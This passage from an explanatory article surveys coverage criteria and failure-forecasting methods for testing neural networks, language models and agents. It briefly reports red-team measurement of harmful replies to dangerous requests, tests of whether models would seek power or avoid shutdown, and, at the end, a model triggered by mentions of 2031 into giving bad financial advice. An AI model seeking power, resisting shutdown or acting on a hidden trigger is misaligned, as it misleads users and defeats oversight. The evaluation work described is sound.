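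Each input's score is more useful than the set's coverage for choosing which inputs to label. Chen and colleagues found networks for which many adversarial examples had higher surprise scores than ordinary pictures, yet surprise coverage barely changed because the scores were so close together that they fell into only a few buckets. Ranking the pictures by score would still have put many of the failures near the top.

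The network's own uncertainty offers a cheaper ranking. DeepGini, presented by Feng and others in 2020, gives each input the score

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. If the network assigns 98% to one class and 2% to another, the score is about 0.04, and if it is split evenly between the two, the score is 0.5. People label the inputs with the highest scores first. This ranking needs no record of individual neurons, but it puts an error that the network makes with 98% confidence near the bottom of the list.

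## Can coverage be measured for large language models?

Most of the evidence on coverage criteria comes from image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended it to transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. The researchers used six open models, BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA. BERT dates from 2018 and has 110 million weights. The largest, LLaMA, dates from 2023 and has only 7 billion. The researchers trained the models to sort news stories by subject, rate film reviews, decide whether two questions mean the same, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested translation and summarisation.

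The researchers' seven criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, NLC, a variant called NLC+, and causality-aware coverage. The last is the share of connections between neurons for which the tests show that one neuron affects the other. The researchers left out sign-sign coverage because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of tests.

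A transformer calculates each neuron's activation separately for every token, so Ren and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole text. Averaging makes the scores stable, but a neuron that responds strongly to only a few tokens can have a low average. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on 39 others has an average of 0.25, which is below most of the thresholds they used.

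### Errors and harmless noise

The researchers began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 altered texts that the model got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. In one example, the model still answered correctly when "How" was changed to "Htow", but not when "medicine" was changed to "medicwne". The table shows how many percentage points each addition contributed to coverage in GPT-2 and LLaMA, which write text one token at a time, as chatbots do.

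| Criterion | Harmless changes | Changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Many of these differences were statistically significant, so errors probably do add some coverage. But a tester who saw boundary coverage rise by 22 points could not tell whether the new texts had caused any errors. The average difference across all the models and criteria was tiny. The paper gives it as 0.32% in its summary and 0.28% in a calculation in its results, while the 33 differences in its table average about 0.23 percentage points. NLC fell whichever texts the researchers added.

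The criteria were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets of near-copies of a few of them, one the same size as the original set and one larger. A criterion that detects variety should give the originals the highest coverage and the smaller set of near-copies the lowest. This held in 26 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and setting on the classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. They also tested whether coverage rose when a set from one class doubled in size, and was higher still when half of the larger set came from a second class. This held in 30 of 33 cases.

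These were easy tests, because a tester can easily detect near-copies without looking inside a model and can count classes directly. In both tests, part of the expected order depended only on the number of texts. A measure of variety would be more useful for a chatbot, because users' requests don't come sorted into classes, but the study did not test a chatbot.

### Does coverage guidance help?

Ren and colleagues also built a fuzzer that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. It started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 new ones with each method.

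| Guidance | New texts that caused an error |
|---|---|
| none | 15.89% |
| neuron coverage | 16.04% |
| strong activation | 18.01% |
| boundary | 18.15% |
| all three | 20.45% |

The combined criteria therefore gained 4.56 percentage points, which matches the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 3.35%, which appears nowhere in the results. The gain from neuron coverage alone, 0.15 points, could easily be due to chance. On translation and summarisation, random changes lowered a standard output-quality score by 7.11%, and changes guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65%.

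This is better evidence for coverage guidance than the studies of image classifiers produced, but it has weaknesses. The guided fuzzer kept texts that raised coverage and changed them again, while the random method, as described, changed only the original texts. A text with several replaced words is more likely to confuse a model, but its meaning is also more likely to have changed. Using three criteria keeps more texts, so it probably also makes more changes to each text. Comparing the guided fuzzer with one that kept texts at random would show how much of the gain comes from coverage.

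The other weakness is that the paper lists a time of about 265 seconds for the combined criteria on the classification tasks but none for random changes. At its success rate of 15.89%, the random method would need about 12,870 texts to find as many errors as the guided one. If tracking coverage added the whole 265 seconds, the random method could catch up by testing 11 extra texts a second in that time, which models of this size could probably do easily.

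The results were similar for the smallest and largest models compared. It is unknown whether they hold for current models, which are far larger and write open-ended replies. The amount of computation will be a problem for some criteria, since NLC tracks 100 million covariances for a single layer of 10,000 neurons.

The word "fuzzing" has two other meanings in work on language models. Programs that mutate prompts to test a model's safety training are also called fuzzers. Some researchers also use "fuzzing" for adding random noise to a model's activations instead of changing its input.

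### Who draws up the list?

In ordinary software, a compiler can list every branch that tests should cover, because the branches are in the program. For a language model, researchers have to decide what to count, and they have proposed several alternatives to neurons.

| What the tester counts | Full coverage would mean | Who draws up the list | Does coverage predict failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
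| autoencoder features | every feature is active on at least one prompt | a training algorithm, with a length its designers set | not shown for tests |
| requirements in a prompt | every requirement has a test | the author of the prompt | yes, for code written by a model |
| topics or behaviours | every item has a test | the testers | not shown |
| tools and tool calls | tests use every tool or every permitted connection | the agent's developer | not shown |

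### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a model's activations x into a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. In a simple version, z = max(0, xW), and training adjusts the weights W to minimise

‖x − zWᵀ‖² + λ · (sum of the features in z).

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. Some of the resulting features correspond to recognisable subjects, such as dogs or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses such features to look for subjects that benchmarks miss. It reports that recording the features adds only a few percent to the computation for a model with 8 billion weights.

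Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, measured how many features a collection of texts activates.

| Model | Features in the autoencoder | Share activated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32,000 | 71.9% |
| GPT-2 | 128,000 | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 65,000 | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 16,000 | 96.8% |

In the two rows for GPT-2, the longer list of features has lower coverage, even though the texts activated about 50,000 of its features and only 23,000 of the shorter list's. A developer could therefore raise the percentage just by choosing a smaller autoencoder.

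Joshi and colleagues also measured how coverage grows with the number of prompts. For several autoencoders attached to a model's first layer, coverage passed 99% after about 2¹⁴ prompts (16,384, though the paper gives this as 8,000). With similar numbers of prompts, coverage was lower in deeper layers, probably because some features are very rare and others never activate. If a feature is active on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A feature that is active on one prompt in 100,000 therefore has about a 15% chance of appearing in 16,384 prompts. A tester could use the Good-Turing estimate, which is based on the number of items seen exactly once, to estimate how often further prompts would activate new features.

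A feature can stay inactive even when the tests cover its subject. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes two reasons. An autoencoder may split one concept among several features, or a specialised feature may absorb a broader one. For example, a text about Paris might activate a feature for Paris but leave a general feature for cities inactive. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its settings. In one artificial experiment with 128 known features, a common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50.

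A shorter list of relevant features may be more useful. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, had a language model pick out the features that matter for a task. They then calculated

coverage = (relevant features active in the new data) / (relevant features active in a large reference collection).

If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the new data activates 150 of those, coverage is 75%. Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with a model's performance after training on the data. Training on 2,000 examples written for missing features matched an earlier method that used 300,000. However, these examples were chosen for training, and an example that activates a missing feature may teach a model something without revealing a failure when used as a test.

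### Requirements in a prompt

When a language model writes a program, the prompt serves as its specification. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure the share of its requirements that have a test. One of their examples asks for a function with three requirements:

1. average the whole numbers from n to m,
2. round the result and convert it to binary,
3. return −1 if n is greater than m.

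Suppose the model omits the third requirement. Tests with the inputs (1, 5) and (7, 13) run every line of the faulty program and pass. A test with the input (7, 5) reveals the fault, because the program returns a binary zero instead of −1. This test adds no code coverage, since coverage measures only the code that the model wrote.

To match tests with requirements, Tambon and colleagues split the prompt into sentences and ask a language model whether each test follows from the prompt. They then increase the model's attention to one requirement and ask again. If "yes" becomes more probable, they count the requirement as covered. They measure this change as a drop in surprise, −log p, where p is the probability of "yes". If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.22.

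The researchers compared tests written to raise this coverage with tests written to raise code coverage, on two collections of programming problems.

| Collection | Faults found using prompt coverage | Faults found using code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 49% | 18% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57% | 24% |

Higher prompt coverage was also associated with better fault detection for the same number of tests. Of the alternatives to neuron coverage, prompt coverage has the most direct evidence that it helps find faults. But the faults were in small, ordinary programs. A test suite with full coverage could still miss half of the inputs that break a requirement, and coverage doesn't account for requirements the author forgot to write down.

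The same idea might work for the written instructions a company gives its chatbot. If one instruction is that customers can return goods within 30 days, a tester can check that the tests include at least one question about returns. But one question would count as full coverage of that rule, even if the chatbot failed on other wordings of the question, as the models tested with LLMorph often did.

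### Behaviours and tool calls

Testers can also list the behaviours or topics they care about and write tests for each. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Bloom, which generates scenarios for a specified behaviour and measures how often it occurs and how severe it is. This gives a failure rate for each item, which is more informative than a record that the item was tested. But 100% coverage only means that the testers tried everything on their list, which may leave out behaviours they didn't think of.

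Coverage is more concrete for agents because they act by calling tools, such as a calendar or a search engine, which can be counted. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the agent calls during testing, so calling 3 of 10 tools gives 30% coverage. One trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones.

The order of an agent's tool calls contains more information, and *VeriGrey* (2026) uses it to guide security tests of agents. Covering every sequence is impossible, however, because ten tools allow 100,000 sequences of five calls and 10 billion sequences of ten. Counting only pairs of successive calls would reduce the number to 100. AFL counts edges instead of whole paths for the same reason.

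Some systems divide a job among several agents, and the developer specifies which tools each may use and which agents may pass work to each other. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) presents a method that extracts these rules automatically. From ten systems with 49 agents and 47 tools, the method derived 403 items for tests to cover. One item might be that an agent uses a certain tool, and another that it never uses a forbidden one. The criteria do not check whether the final answer is right, so the paper acknowledges that a system can have high coverage and still give poor responses. The paper also reports only one run of each evaluation, although an agent may choose different tools on another run.

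Ordinary branch coverage is also useful for testing LLM agents. An agent's harness is the conventional code that runs the model and carries out its decisions, and many of its if-statements depend on what the model writes. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how well existing tests covered these conditions. Of 165 conditions that handle tool actions, the tests tried every outcome of 63 and never reached 64. Of 30 conditions that enforce rules, they fully covered 15. Coverage was lower in other categories. A tester can improve these figures by feeding the harness prepared replies in place of the model's, without having to define a path through a neural network.

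### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may not need a list of a model's parts to estimate how often it will fail. The simplest method is to run many realistic prompts and count the failures. If n independent tests produce none, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate a run of n passes has a 5% chance:

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

After 100,000 passes, the rate could therefore be 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a behaviour would occur on prompts like those of real users. According to Eshra and colleagues, it has the same weakness with rare events.

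Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that produced a safe reply once might produce a bad one on the thousandth try. They estimate the probability, p, of a bad reply for every prompt in a small test, then examine how p grows among the riskiest prompts and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts.

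1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for ψ to forecast the riskiest of n prompts.

The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value, so the forecast continues as follows:

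| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Chance of a bad reply to the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safer than it is.

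They also tried multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, using many different instructions to describe its job. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice on such a question may differ from what it would do in a real task.

Estimating a tiny probability of failure for each prompt can take thousands of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by sampling from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular failing reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling.

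Testing only one reply per prompt can be misleading. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the likeliest token. When it gave 10,000 varied replies to each request, an automatic judge considered at least one reply harmful for 74% of the requests. The judge's errors matter at this scale, because a judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of the requests even if no reply were harmful.

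Small rewordings sometimes changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt can't be relied on for similar ones. Any overall failure rate therefore depends on which prompts the tester samples. Eshra and colleagues make this explicit by defining an artificial distribution of prompts and estimating how often a model's replies to those prompts are extremely long or repetitive.

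Their method resembles a coverage-guided fuzzer, which keeps the inputs that make progress. It runs a batch of prompts, keeps the tenth with the longest replies, and generates similar prompts whose replies are at least as long as the shortest one kept. It then repeats the process with a higher length limit. If this takes two rounds and 30% of the replies in the last batch exceed the final limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. An ordinary fuzzer would also find the long replies, but it would not record how rare they were among the original prompts. The researchers needed as few as 200 prompts for an estimate, though they warn that the estimate does not represent the rate in real use.

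Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use. They did not test what happens when usage changes. Their largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular service receives. The assumption can fail for the model that gives bad financial advice whenever a message mentions 2031. A forecast based on messages from 2026 might correctly predict few failures for the following year but be far too low once people start planning for 2031.
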